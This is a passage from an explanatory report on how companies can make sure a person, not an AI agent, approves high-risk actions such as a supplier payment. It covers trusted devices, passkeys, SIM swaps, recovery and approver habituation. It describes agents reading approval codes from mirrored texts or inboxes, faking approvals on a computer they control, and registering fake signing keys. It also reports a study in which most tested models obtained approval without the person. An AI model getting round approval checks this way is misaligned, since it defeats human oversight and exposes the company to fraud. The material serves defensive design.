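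NIST wrote this rule for people logging in, and "participation" is harder to judge when an agent is involved. A person who lets an agent handle her messages has agreed to let it read them in general, but she takes no part when it reads a particular approval code.

### Mirrored phones and shared accounts

Many people connect their phones to their computers. Microsoft's Phone Link, which comes with Windows 10 and 11, copies a phone's texts, notifications and call logs to a PC. If the head of finance uses it on the computer where the agent runs, a code sent to her phone also arrives on that computer, and the agent can get it without access to her phone.

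Infosecurity Magazine's *CloudZ Malware Abuses Phone Link to Steal SMS OTPs* describes malware that checks infected PCs for an active Phone Link session, so that its operators can collect texts and codes without touching the phone. Researchers at Cisco Talos, who analysed it, traced the activity back to at least January 2026. The Hacker News' *Windows Phone Link Exploited by CloudZ RAT to Steal Credentials and OTPs* (2026) quotes them as saying, more cautiously than Infosecurity's headline, that the intention was to steal login details and "potentially" one-time passwords. The case is good evidence that attackers are trying to steal codes through Phone Link, but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

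An approval app that requires a fingerprint is safer. The agent may learn from a mirrored notification that a request is waiting, but someone still has to touch the phone's sensor to approve it. An app with only an approve button is less safe, because some mirroring software also lets the computer send taps to the phone.

A messaging account open on both devices creates the same problem without any malware. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email, then tried to verify their owner's identity by asking for confirmation through his chat account, which was the account that might have been compromised.

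Email is no better. Circle, which offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, emails the owner a code before it changes an agent's spending limits. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) report in *I-HITL* that Circle's documentation now tells users never to give an agent unrestricted access to that inbox. They call the warning sensible but point out that it leaves users to keep the agent and the inbox separate. Someone who bought an agent to handle her email will be tempted to ignore the warning, and an agent that works in her browser may find the inbox already open.

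### Agents and malware on the phone

An agent can also run on the phone itself. Android has an accessibility permission for apps that help people with disabilities. IBM's *Pushka* explains that it lets an app read the screen, tap buttons and operate other apps for the user. Breckenridge and colleagues note that phone agents commonly rely on it. An agent with this permission can read a code from a text message or authenticator app and press an approve button.

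An agent running on the approver's Android phone cannot supply her fingerprint, because the sensor sends its reading to secure hardware instead of to Android or its apps. She can therefore share the phone with the agent and still be the only one who can approve its actions, if every approval requires her fingerprint and the agent cannot change what she sees. Keeping the agent off that phone would be simpler.

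Banking malware abuses the same permission, and several cases are recent:

- IBM found Pushka, which can enter login details and press buttons for its operators, in several European countries in September 2025.
- RemControl has targeted customers of more than 30 banks in six countries since July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control of Android Devices*. It can read the screen and cover a banking app with a page of its own.
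- RatHat steals login codes and screen-lock PINs, as Arntz (2026), in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, reports. A stolen PIN could matter if an approval app accepts the PIN in place of a fingerprint.
- Taiwanese police received more than 100 reports of online banking theft between September and 21 November 2026. *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026) relays their finding that some victims' phones carried a trojan that allows remote control. In other cases, thieves had logged in from unknown devices, so the trojan may not explain all of the losses.

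It is hard to tell how common such infections are. SC Media's *Mobile banking trojans expand capabilites; 66% now allow full device takeover* reports that 66% of the 34 malware families that the security company Zimperium studied can take full control of a phone, although its count of 25 families would make the share 74%. Both figures are shares of malware families, not of phones, and Zimperium sells protection against such malware.

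In the Pushka and Taiwanese cases, the victim had to install an app from outside the official store and then grant it the accessibility permission. A company can block both steps on the phones its approvers use.

A fingerprint requirement alone is not enough against this kind of malware. If RemControl can cover a banking app, similar software might cover an approval screen. The head of finance would then see 4,800 euros for the packaging supplier, touch the sensor, and unknowingly approve a different payment.

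### Why the agent's computer cannot prove approval

These cases suggest that an approval has to come from somewhere the agent does not control. Breckenridge and colleagues prove this for a simple model with a person, a computer that the agent controls completely, and a service that must decide whether to act. Everything the person and the service send each other passes through the computer.

Breckenridge and colleagues ask for two properties. The service must accept an approval when an honest person gives one, and nobody should be able to make it accept an action the person has not approved. The first property rules out a service that stays safe by refusing everything. They prove that no procedure in this model can have both properties.

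In the supplier payment example, the service normally sends the payment details to the computer, which displays them to the head of finance and passes her answer back. An agent in control of the computer could send back an approval without asking her. The service would receive exactly what it receives when she approves, so it could not accept her approvals without also accepting the agent's.

The proof assumes that she and the service share no secret beforehand, but a password would not make the arrangement secure, because she would have to type it into the agent's computer, which could then attach it to another payment.

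Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that complete control of the computer is a strong assumption and that software restrictions on agents are effective in many cases. The proof therefore shows only that an on-screen prompt cannot guarantee a person's approval once the agent controls the computer, not that every such prompt will fail. Nine of the ten models they tested obtained an approval without the person in at least one run.

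### The two links a trusted device needs

The solution is to have the user approve high-risk actions through a separate channel that the agent does not control, such as a phone, secure hardware attached to the computer, or even a visit to a bank branch.

```
WITHOUT A TRUSTED DEVICE: no guarantee

  Person <-----> Agent's computer <-----> Service

WITH A TRUSTED DEVICE: a guarantee, if both links hold

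  Person <-----> Agent's computer <-----> Service
    ^                                        ^
    |  link 1                        link 2  |
    +----------> Trusted device <------------+
```

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the device helps only if each link meets a condition.

- **Link 1, between the person and the device.** Either the device can show her something that the agent cannot read, or she can tell the device something that the agent cannot fake.
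- **Link 2, between the device and the service.** Either the service can send the device something that the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something that the agent cannot fake.

The guarantee requires both links to hold, and together they are sufficient, at least in a model where nobody can forge a digital signature. Data on link 2 can pass through the agent's computer, as it does with a USB device, because encryption or a signature can protect it.

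There are two ways to satisfy the first condition. The device could show the head of finance the payment and a new code on a private screen, and she would type the code into her computer to approve. The agent could not guess the code, which would work only for that payment. Alternatively, she could approve the payment on the device itself, using a button or fingerprint sensor that software cannot operate.

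An approval device needs a trustworthy screen as well as a button, because pressing the button signals approval without identifying what is being approved. Without that screen, the agent's computer could show the head of finance the payment to the packaging supplier, while pressing the button makes the device sign a transfer to someone else.

The second condition stops the agent from registering a fake device. Without it, the agent could create a signing key when the company sets up approvals and present it to the service as the approver's. Every later signature made with that key would look valid to the service, and the approver's real phone would never receive a request.

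### How common devices compare

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these conditions to products that people already use.

| Device or method | Link to the person | Link to the service | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | Fails: the agent may read the code | Fails: the device has no key of its own | No |
| Code from an authenticator app | Fails: the code does not identify the action | Fails: the agent may see the app's secret during set-up | No |
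| Push app (Duo Mobile) | Holds, under favourable assumptions | Fails: the service cannot check where the key came from | No |
| Security key without a screen | Fails: the agent's computer describes the action | Holds | No |
| Hardware with its own screen and buttons (Wultra Talisman, Ledger) | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Holds | Holds | Yes |

Security keys are among the strongest tools for logging in, where they provide the required proof that the key is present. But an approval also has to show what the person agreed to, and a key with only a button cannot display that.

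A company could get the full guarantee from Duo's push app on Android if it trusted Duo to check phones properly and report answers honestly. This assumes, as Breckenridge and colleagues did, that the app signs what it displays and that the company requires a fingerprint and turns off fallbacks such as texted codes. They could not inspect the app's code. Even under these assumptions, Duo tells the service only that the person approved or refused, so the company could not verify the guarantee for itself or prove an approval to an auditor.

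Ledger devices, which people mostly use for cryptocurrency, would need a purpose-built app because Ledger's current apps do not do this job. Banks and companies issue the Talisman to their own customers.

Breckenridge and colleagues also consider an approver who wants the agent to approve for her. The head of finance, tired of prompts, might copy her signing key to the agent's computer, then blame the agent if a payment goes wrong. A device that never releases its key prevents this. Many Ledger apps instead use keys that the owner can restore from a list of recovery words, which protects an honest approver but doesn't stop a dishonest one from giving the agent her key. The researchers call the first level of protection strong and the second weak. Countersign and the other Ledger and Talisman set-ups in the table reach the strong level.

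The researchers classified the products using documentation and reasoning, without testing attacks on them, and they designed one of the two kinds of device that passed. The model also doesn't cover whether the approver reads the request or, in a company with many approvers, whether the right one answers.

### Checking the phone with attestation

Attestation lets a service check that a device created its key in secure hardware and whether the key can ever leave that hardware. The device provides a signed statement of both facts, and the service checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer or, for a phone, from Google or Apple. An agent that generated a key on its own computer would have no such statement.

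Countersign uses attestation for both the key and the app. When a head of finance enrols her phone, the service confirms that the key belongs to a genuine copy of Countersign. When a payment needs approval, the app displays it and asks for her fingerprint, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. Each phone app needs only about 150 lines of core code, so ordinary developers could implement this approach. However, Android phones and iPhones provide different attestation evidence.

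| What the service needs to know | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the genuine app? | Google confirms it | Apple confirms it |
| Is the operating system unmodified? | Google reports on it | Apple provides no evidence |
| Can the key leave the phone? | No, and the phone's hardware attests to this | No, and the genuine app vouches for this |
| Does each signature need a fingerprint or face scan? | Yes, and the phone's hardware attests to this | Yes, according to the app |
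| How recent is the check? | Google checks again at each approval | Apple's check dates from enrolment |

Attestation describes the phone only at the moment of the check. On Android, Countersign requests a new report with each approval, but that report cannot reveal whether the kernel has been attacked since the phone last started. On an iPhone, such an attack could have gone undetected at any time since enrolment. The service also depends on Google and Apple, and an outage at either would stop new enrolments on that company's phones.

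On Android, Countersign blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen and checks that nothing is covering it before accepting an answer. iPhones do not let one app draw over another. On an Android phone, an app with the accessibility permission could still read the payment details, which is a loss of privacy. It could not approve anything, because Countersign requires a fingerprint, which the app cannot fake, rather than a code that it might read.

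### The end of Android Protected Confirmation

Countersign still trusts the phone's operating system to show the right payment. Android used to offer a feature that avoided this, Android Protected Confirmation. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* explains that a small, isolated part of the phone's processor drew the prompt, so the user's approval would stand even if someone had compromised Android or its kernel. An app could then sign the message that the user had seen. Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the screen was not confidential, but Breckenridge and colleagues' conditions require only a trustworthy screen and a confirmation that software cannot fake.

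The feature was available on supported phones from Android 9, but few developers used it. It was also a burden for phone makers. Johnson, in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a change to Android's code, explains that each manufacturer had to maintain a large amount of its own display software in the isolated part of the processor, with no common version to share. Bires, in *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid that change because it had accidentally withdrawn only part of the feature. By October 2026, however, Breckenridge and colleagues reported that Android had deprecated the feature, meaning that developers should no longer rely on it.

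They want Google to bring it back and Apple to build an equivalent. Agent approvals might give developers more reason to use it, but manufacturers would still bear the cost. Until then, a company that does not want to trust a phone's operating system needs separate hardware with a screen.

### A trusted screen on the agent's own computer

The head of finance might not need a second device if her computer could show her the payment on a screen the agent cannot alter. Kodathala and colleagues' comparison of such a screen with the phone supports this. The two matched in 137 of 140 cases, and also matched every time in the AgentDojo tests.

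The two studies make opposite assumptions about the screen, which is why this result seems to conflict with the proof that the agent's computer is not enough. Kodathala and colleagues kept the screen out of their simulated attacker's reach, so in Breckenridge and colleagues' terms it was a trusted device inside the computer. Breckenridge and colleagues' proof applies when the agent controls the whole computer, including the screen.

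Whether to trust an approval prompt on the machine where the agent runs depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can run any command on a developer's laptop, the developer has little reason to trust a prompt on that laptop. An agent confined to a few tools on a well-isolated system is less likely to be able to tamper with the prompt, so an on-screen prompt may be good enough for everyday actions.

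Phone approval also cannot protect anything the agent can reach directly. A coding agent with permission to delete files on a laptop can do so without approval. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that protecting local files with phone approval requires a separate service on the laptop, isolated from the agent, that controls access to them. The payment gate already controls access to the company's money, because only it holds the bank credentials.

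An on-computer prompt would be little use for the invoice agent, because the agent runs on a server in the evening, while the head of finance is on a train. She needs a device that can receive the request there, so the company must choose between an ordinary push app, an attested one, and separate hardware that she would have to carry.

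## Proving that the right person answered

When an approval for the 4,800-euro payment comes back from the head of finance's phone, the company still has to establish who gave it.

### Possession, presence and entitlement

Possession means that the answer came from the phone the head of finance enrolled. Presence means that she was holding it. Entitlement means that the company allows her to approve this payment today. A tap on an approve button proves possession at most, because a colleague who picks up her unlocked phone can tap it too.

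A PIN or fingerprint check is evidence that the approver is present. NIST requires this check to be separate from unlocking the phone, although the approver may use the same finger for both. Agencies can relax the rule for phones that they manage and that lock themselves quickly. A company would do better not to copy that exception for payments, since someone else may be holding a phone that its owner unlocked two minutes ago.

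A fingerprint reader will rarely accept a stranger's finger, because NIST allows no more than one false match in 10,000 attempts. A PIN is easier to get past, because a colleague may have watched the operator type it. NIST also requires services to offer an alternative to biometrics, so they can't rely on fingerprints alone.

With each passkey signature, the phone sends a "user present" flag if someone touched the device and a separate "user verified" flag if it checked a PIN or biometric. Anyone's touch sets the "user present" flag, despite its name. NIST tells services to inspect the "user verified" flag and to count the passkey as a single factor if that flag is missing. An approval gate should refuse any answer without it. The flag doesn't show whether the person used a PIN or a fingerprint, though an optional extension can.

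No login method can establish whether someone is entitled to approve an action. If the head of finance resigns on Friday, her fingerprint will still work on Saturday unless someone revokes her access. NIST requires services to withdraw credentials promptly from people who no longer qualify for them. But she could also keep her job and lose only her authority over payments, so the gate needs its own list of who may approve what and must check it when the answer arrives.

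An access token is weaker evidence than any of these checks. NIST forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token can outlast the user's session. For example, a token from a morning approval is no evidence that anyone is watching the agent that afternoon.

### Five ways to answer

The table compares common ways for a person to answer a login or approval request.

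| Method | Secret | What travels | What a correct answer shows | What an impostor can relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | A short code that the service generates | The code, over the phone network and then through whatever page she types it into | Someone could read messages sent to her number | The code |
| App-generated code | A long-term key that the phone and the service both hold | Only the current code, through the page she types it into | Someone had the app or a copy of its key | The code, until it changes |
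| Push prompt | A key that identifies the enrolled app | A yes or no, straight from the app to the service | Someone tapped on the enrolled phone | The login attempt that triggers the prompt |
| Push prompt with PIN or biometric | The same key, plus a PIN or biometric that stays on the phone | A yes or no, straight from the app to the service | Someone passed the phone's check | The login attempt that triggers the prompt |
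| Passkey | A private key that the service never receives | A signature that works only for one site | Someone used the passkey and, if the flag is set, passed the device's check | Nothing that the real site will accept |

App-generated codes avoid the phone network, but the service must keep a copy of every user's key. Anyone who steals those keys can generate the users' codes. With passkeys, the service stores only public keys, which cannot produce a signature.

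NIST requires a clock-based code to change at least every two minutes, though services may allow some extra time for typing and for differences between clocks. This short lifetime gives little protection against an impostor who uses the code within seconds.

### How a relaying site defeats codes and prompts

Suppose the head of finance follows a link to a page that imitates the gate's login page. She types her password, and the fake page forwards it to the real gate. The gate texts her a code, which she also types into the fake page, and the page forwards that too. The gate has received the right password and code in time, so it opens a session for whoever runs the fake page. The fake bank site Schneier described in 2005 worked the same way.

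A push prompt saves the user from typing a code, but an attacker who forwards her password to the real login service can still get in. The service sends a genuine prompt to her phone, which she expects because she is trying to log in at that moment. When she approves it, the attacker is logged in. A fingerprint check doesn't help, because she really is the person holding the phone.

NIST does not consider out-of-band methods or typed codes phishing-resistant. It defines phishing resistance as keeping secrets and valid answers from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. A code typed by hand cannot meet this definition because nothing ties it to the session the user thinks she is opening.

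Relaying is less useful to an impostor against the approval of an agent's payment. The gate itself sends the question to the approver's phone, so she has no page to type into, and her answer can release only the stored payment. An impostor would gain more by relaying her login to the gate's website, if that site lets her enrol another phone or raise a payment limit. The company needs phishing-resistant login on that site even if approvals arrive as push prompts.

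### Why a passkey fails on the wrong site

When the head of finance creates a passkey for the gate, her phone generates a key pair and links it to the gate's domain name. At each later login, her browser passes on the domain name of the site it is connected to. An imitation site has a different name, so the phone finds no matching passkey and signs nothing, even if she doesn't notice the misspelt address. The imitation can forward the real gate's challenge, but the browser still passes on the imitation's domain name.

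NIST calls this verifier name binding. It considers another method, channel binding, more secure because the answer works only on one particular encrypted connection. Channel binding stops even an impostor who has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's name. US government smart cards use it, but most companies will find passkeys easier to adopt.

The protection appears to work well in practice. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known attacks on passkeys and added some of their own in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*. They concluded that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources, and that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". That claim covers only impostor sites, and NIST lists other threats, including malware that operates a connected security device without its owner's consent and attackers who take over a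 session after a proper login.

Many passkeys synchronise to the owner's other devices through a cloud account. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) finds that synchronised passkeys resist phishing as well as those that stay on one device. However, their security also depends on how well the cloud account is protected and who else can get into it. If a passkey synchronises to the laptop where an agent runs, the agent may also be able to access it.

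The gate can prevent this when she enrols by refusing any passkey with the "backup eligible" flag, which shows that the passkey can synchronise, whether or not it has done so. NIST's highest assurance level similarly excludes synchronised keys because it requires a key that cannot leave its hardware.

### How far NIST's login rules carry over

NIST published SP 800-63B-4, the current edition of its login rules, in July 2025. It covers people who log in to US government systems over a network, and other organisations may adopt it. Its three assurance levels describe how confident a service can be about who has logged in. The middle level requires the service to offer a phishing-resistant option, and the highest requires everyone to use one. None of the levels covers whether a person meant to approve a particular action, such as paying a supplier, so a company has to decide which rules suit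 approvals.

| NIST's rule for login | For approving an agent's action |
|---|---|
| Out-of-band methods do not count as phishing-resistant | Applies to any login that can change who approves; binding limits the harm from a single relayed approval |
| Services may not use email | Applies with more force, because the agent may be able to read the inbox |
| Services may use texts and calls only under restrictions | Applies in full |
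| A login lapses unless the person completes it within ten minutes | Suits the identity check, but not the wait for an answer |
| Each code works only once | Applies in full |

Sending codes over the telephone network is the only authentication method on NIST's restricted list. An organisation that uses it has to assess and accept the risk, warn its users, offer them at least one unrestricted alternative and plan for when NIST no longer allows it. A company that follows these rules can still text a code to the head of finance.

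The 2025 edition also lifted a ban on sending codes to internet phone numbers, according to NIST's *Change Log*. Messages to such a number can arrive on a computer, so a company that texts codes should check that the codes don't reach the machine the agent uses.

The ten-minute limit makes sense for someone waiting at a login page. The head of finance may not look at her phone for an hour, and the invoice probably won't have changed by then. The gate could hold the payment until the next day and start the ten minutes only when she opens the request. A long hold risks paying the invoice twice, so the gate should check that nobody has settled it in the meantime.

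### SIM swapping

In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a mobile network to move the victim's phone number to a SIM card the criminal controls. If the victim is the head of finance, her phone loses its signal and her texted codes go to the criminal's phone. App keys and passkeys stay on her phone, so a SIM swap doesn't expose them unless the company lets them be reset through her phone number.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the latest official US loss figures, which come from complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

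| Year | SIM-swap complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million |

Reported losses from SIM swaps fell by almost two-thirds in two years, while complaints fell by only about a tenth. SIM swaps accounted for less than 0.1% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Actual losses are probably higher, because many victims never file a complaint and some may report only the theft that followed the swap.

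British figures have moved the other way. Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) reports nearly 3,000 cases in 2024, based on the database that this fraud prevention service runs for banks, telecoms companies and others. The consumer organisation Which? gives a 2023 figure of 289. A 1,055% rise from 289 would give more than 3,300 cases, so one of the numbers must be imprecise, but cases rose roughly tenfold.

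Cifas recorded a further 38% rise in 2025, according to Cavaglieri's *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*. The first half of 2026 was 402% above the same months of 2025, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), which does not give the number of cases.

Cifas counts cases its members record, and the FBI counts complaints from victims, so the two trends are hard to compare. Neither set of figures shows how often criminals used a SIM swap to approve a company's payment, but both show that a phone number can change hands without its owner's consent. That is reason enough not to rely on one for approvals. A company that still uses texted codes can follow NIST's advice and check for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending one.

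### Enrolment, replacement and fallback

An attacker who wants to approve payments as the head of finance doesn't have to defeat her passkey. Getting the company to accept a different phone would do just as well. If there are *n* ways to obtain an approval, and the *i*th would cost an attacker *c*ᵢ, the cost of a successful attack is

min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ).

Suppose an attacker could defeat the passkey for 50,000 euros in time and equipment, take over the operator's phone number to receive a fallback code by text message for 1,000, or talk the help desk into enrolling a new phone for 500. These figures are invented, but they show why the system is only as secure as its cheapest route. Doubling the cost of defeating the passkey would still leave the attacker paying 500. Fixing the help desk would raise that only to 1,000, because the text message would then be the cheapest route.

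NIST calls account recovery the weak point in many login systems. It says that services often have few ways to identify someone who has lost her credentials, and that they turn to cheaper, less secure methods because call centres are expensive to run.

#### First enrolment

Attestation can show that a phone is genuine but not whose it is, so it doesn't stop an attacker from enrolling a real phone in the head of finance's name.

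Before a person adds a device, NIST requires her to log in at the highest authentication level her account supports or the highest level at which she will use the new device, whichever is lower. The service must also notify her through a separate channel that the device was added.

If the operator links a new phone with a code, the code works only once, expires within ten minutes, and must not be sent by email. She could still be tricked into typing it into a fake site. NIST notes that a QR code from a session she has already logged in to is safer, because it normally includes the service's real address.

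These rules assume that the approver already has a credential, so they don't help with issuing her first one. A company with only a few approvers can enrol each approver's phone in person, with someone present who knows the approver.

#### A lost phone

*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) says that passkeys remove the need for recovery because users have no secret to remember. But it also warns that a passkey bound to one device is lost if the device is lost. An approver whose passkey is bound to her phone would therefore still need a way to recover access if she lost the phone.

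NIST advises services to treat a lost device as stolen. Its guidance lets users report the loss with a single factor, such as a password, because failing to block a stolen phone usually does more harm than blocking a phone by mistake. Getting a replacement should be much harder. A company can apply the same principle by letting anyone on the finance team suspend the head of finance's phone, but none of them enrol a new one for her.

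NIST recognises several ways to regain an account:

- a recovery code that the person saved earlier, ideally on paper
- a new code that the service sends to an address she registered
- a code that the service sends to a trusted contact
- a repeat of the original identity check

Recovery codes sent to a registered address need particular care when an agent is involved. NIST bars email for login but explicitly allows it for these codes, which can be as short as six digits. What else the person has to provide depends on how strongly the account is protected. A company could therefore protect approvals with a passkey but send part of what is needed to replace that passkey to an inbox the agent reads.

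Avoiding recovery altogether is better. NIST encourages people to keep at least two means of logging in. If the head of finance has enrolled a second phone or an approval device with its own screen and keeps it at home, she can use it to enrol a replacement with full-strength authentication, and nobody has to decide whether a caller is really her.

#### Help desks and weaker fallbacks

A help desk that can enrol phones can, in effect, approve payments. Callers may impersonate the head of finance, and NIST warns that support staff may collude with an attacker. The company can require a second employee to confirm each replacement phone and have the gate notify every address on file. NIST requires services to support at least two such addresses and to include instructions for disputing the change in the notice. The gate could also limit a new phone to small payments for the first two days, which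 would give the real head of finance time to object.

A fallback is a weaker method that the service offers when the usual one fails, such as a "Try another way" link that leads to a texted code. An attacker can choose that link too, so the company should remove it from the approval gate, even if it keeps a similar one for low-risk logins. Without a fallback, an approver who loses both her devices is locked out until someone checks her identity again. The company therefore needs a plan for decisions that arrive in the meantime.

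### An approver on leave

The same plan has to cover holidays. Suppose the agent requests the 4,800-euro payment on the second day of the head of finance's two-week leave, and the invoice is due in ten days. The company has four options.

**Refusal by default** means the gate holds the request for a set time and then rejects it. This gives nobody new authority, so it creates no new route for an attacker. The supplier gets its money a few days late, and the company may owe a late fee or an apology. If this happens every summer, though, staff will find a way round it. The head of finance may leave her phone and PIN with a colleague, and the company's records will then show that she approved payments she never saw. NIST acknowledges that people can share any login method, for example by having a stand-in answer their push prompts, and that technical controls can do little to stop someone determined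 to share.

**A named deputy** can approve payments openly instead of secretly using a shared phone. The company authorises the financial controller to approve payments up to 5,000 euros for those two weeks. She uses her own phone and passkey, so the record shows who decided. Her authority ends automatically on a set date.

Appointing a deputy is a high-risk action. If the head of finance can do it by email, an attacker who gets into her mailbox can appoint an accomplice to approve payments. She should make the appointment through the gate, with her passkey, before she leaves. The company should also enrol the deputy's phone in advance, because people take shortcuts when a payment is already late. Someone who enters invoices or manages the agent would be a poor choice of deputy, since that person could request a payment and release it.

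**Two-person approval** requires two people to approve the same stored payment, so one stolen phone or one dishonest approver is not enough to authorize it. If the company requires two particular people, no payment can go through while either is on holiday. Letting any two of three people approve solves this.

For illustration, suppose each approver is available on a given day with probability *a* = 0.9 and would wrongly approve a fraudulent request with probability *p* = 0.05, independently of the others.

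| Rule | Chance that enough approvers are available | Chance that a fraudulent request succeeds if all of them see it |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | *a* = 90% | *p* = 5% |
| Two particular people | *a*² = 81% | *p*² = 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³ = 97.2% | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three approvers does better than relying on one on both counts. The real gain against fraud would be smaller, because the approvers' mistakes are not independent. A convincing forged invoice may fool all three, and each may check less carefully because they expect someone else to catch problems. The rule also takes at least two people's time for every payment, which is hard to justify for a routine payment of 4,800 euros but reasonable for a supplier's new bank account.

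**An emergency override** lets a senior person, such as the managing director, release an action without the usual approver. It is meant for cases where waiting would do more damage than a wrong decision, such as when a safety-critical machine has to restart. Attackers can try the override too, so it needs a credential at least as strong as the ordinary one. Using it should immediately alert the other approvers and lead to a review the next day. The agent must not be able to invoke it or decide what counts as an emergency.

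An unpaid packaging invoice due in ten days is not an emergency, so the company should not use the override. The deputy can approve the payment if the account number matches the one the company has paid before. If the account is new, a second approver should check it too, and if nobody suitable is available, the request should lapse. A late fee on 4,800 euros will probably cost less than wrongly approving the payment in a rush.

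## Whether people check before they approve

The right person can approve a request from the right phone without checking it properly. A head of finance might approve a payment to a thief's account because she reads the screen but misses a few wrong digits in the account number. She might have approved so many ordinary invoices that she taps yes without reading, which psychologists call habituation. Or an attacker might send her thirty prompts in one evening until she approves one to stop her phone buzzing, which is called push fatigue.

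People may misread a prompt, approve it from habit or face a flood of prompts, and these failures need different remedies. Software can compare account numbers for them, and sending fewer routine prompts makes approval from habit less likely. Limiting the number of prompts shortens a flood but doesn't help someone who misreads a single prompt.

### Noticing a changed account number

Some banks confirm a transfer by texting the customer the amount, the destination account and a code. She checks that the details match the payment she intended, then enters the code on the bank's website. If malware on her computer has redirected the transfer, the text shows the thief's account number, so she can stop the theft by reading it carefully.

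AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested this kind of confirmation in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). According to a summary of the results in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), 21% of users failed to notice when the attack changed half the digits of the account number. When it changed only one digit out of eight, 61% of the attacks succeeded. The 2010 paper does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are.

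Thieves can rarely get an account number one digit away from the supplier's, so the 61% is close to a worst case. The 21% is probably a better guide to ordinary fraud, but it still means that people approved about one in five redirected payments.

The head of finance may find it harder to check the account number than a bank customer does, because she did not type it herself. International account numbers are also longer than the eight-digit numbers in the experiment, and Alzomai and colleagues expected them to be harder to check.

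They concluded that people cannot reliably verify long strings and proposed having the phone do it instead. In their design, the customer photographs the payment on her computer screen, and her phone reads the photo and compares it with the bank's text. Twelve people tested this with an iPhone 3GS, which read the photo correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. Newer cameras would presumably do better.

An approval gate already holds the account number as data, so it doesn't need a camera. It can look the number up in the company's supplier records and show the approver whether it matches the account used last time. She then reads one short line instead of comparing a long string. This works only if the supplier records are correct.

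### Comparing two codes

More recent experiments have studied login prompts. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested a design in which the login page and the phone prompt each show a code, and the user should approve only if the codes match.

Each of the 65 participants logged in 24 times. In 12 of these logins, they used a desktop computer to log in and a phone to answer the prompt. In the other 12, they did both on the phone. In half of all the logins, the prompt showed a different code from the login page, as it would if it belonged to somebody else's login attempt.

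| Prompt | Share that participants approved |
|---|---|
| Genuine, logging in on a computer | 98.5% |
| Genuine, logging in on the phone | 95.8% |
| Code does not match, either set-up | about 49.5% |

The codes were easy to tell apart. In the researchers' example, the login page shows L1BO and the phone shows JX0E. Using six-character codes instead of four-character ones made no significant difference. The researchers expected more mistakes when people had to switch between apps on one phone, but found no significant difference there either. These results suggest that many of the errors came from people not comparing the codes at all, rather than comparing them badly.

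Before the test, the researchers explained the method and told participants that they could deny anything suspicious. They also had everyone practise on four logins, all of them genuine, so participants practised only approving.

The 49.5% figure is difficult to apply to a workplace. *Real World Decision Making Logging into Secure vs Insecure Websites* (2017) warns that people playing a role in a laboratory are unlikely to behave as securely as when they are personally at risk, so an approver with real money at stake might do better. But half the prompts in the experiment were attacks, while almost every prompt at work is genuine, which gives people much less reason to check. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that people often ignore correct information when they can approve without using it.

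People have even less information to judge by when the prompt shows no code. *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in Just Tap Push based Authentication* (2021) examines attacks in which the attacker logs in at almost the same moment as the user, so that two prompts reach the user's phone together. Only 5% of people raised doubts, and most approved both prompts.

Similarly, an agent might request the packaging payment twice, once to the supplier's account and once to a thief's, and the head of finance might mistake the second request for a repeat of the first. A gate could reduce this risk by showing both requests side by side and marking the difference.

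### When approving becomes a habit

*Things that Make us Stupid*, a set of lecture slides on security design, illustrates habituation with train drivers. The drivers had become so used to a bell as the signal to leave that they pulled away as soon as it rang. Disputes over the roles of driver and guard delayed a fix until 1980, after an accident that killed seven people. The slides compare the drivers to computer users who click OK as soon as a dialog box appears.

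Approving from habit is hard to correct because it nearly always gives the right result. If one agent request in a thousand should be refused, a head of finance who approves everything unread makes the right decision 999 times out of 1,000, so she is unlikely to notice from day-to-day results that she has stopped checking.

Checking is also tedious. Alzomai and colleagues think comparing account numbers is probably acceptable for a single payment but can lead to apathy when people have to do it for every payment.

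*Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found a similar problem with the messages that services send after somebody logs in. More than 95% of participants expected such messages, but over 90% did not want one for every login, and 15% explicitly mentioned fatigue. The study argues that messages about harmless logins teach people to see all of them as unimportant, and recommends sending them only when a login seems suspicious. This is indirect evidence about how people answer approval requests, because the findings are about what people want and login notifications don't require approval.

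A company could measure how often its own approvers miss errors by occasionally sending a test request with a wrong account number, which the gate would block even if someone approved it. A few dozen tests over a year would give a rough error rate for the company's actual staff and screens. The approvers should know that tests happen, and the tests should be rare enough that they add few prompts.

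### Push fatigue and the Uber breach

In a login system, an attacker who has a user's password can send prompts to her phone just by trying to log in. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker can generate hundreds of prompts in a short time this way, a technique it calls "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing". The user may press approve by accident, to make the prompts stop, or because she assumes that one of them came from her own login.

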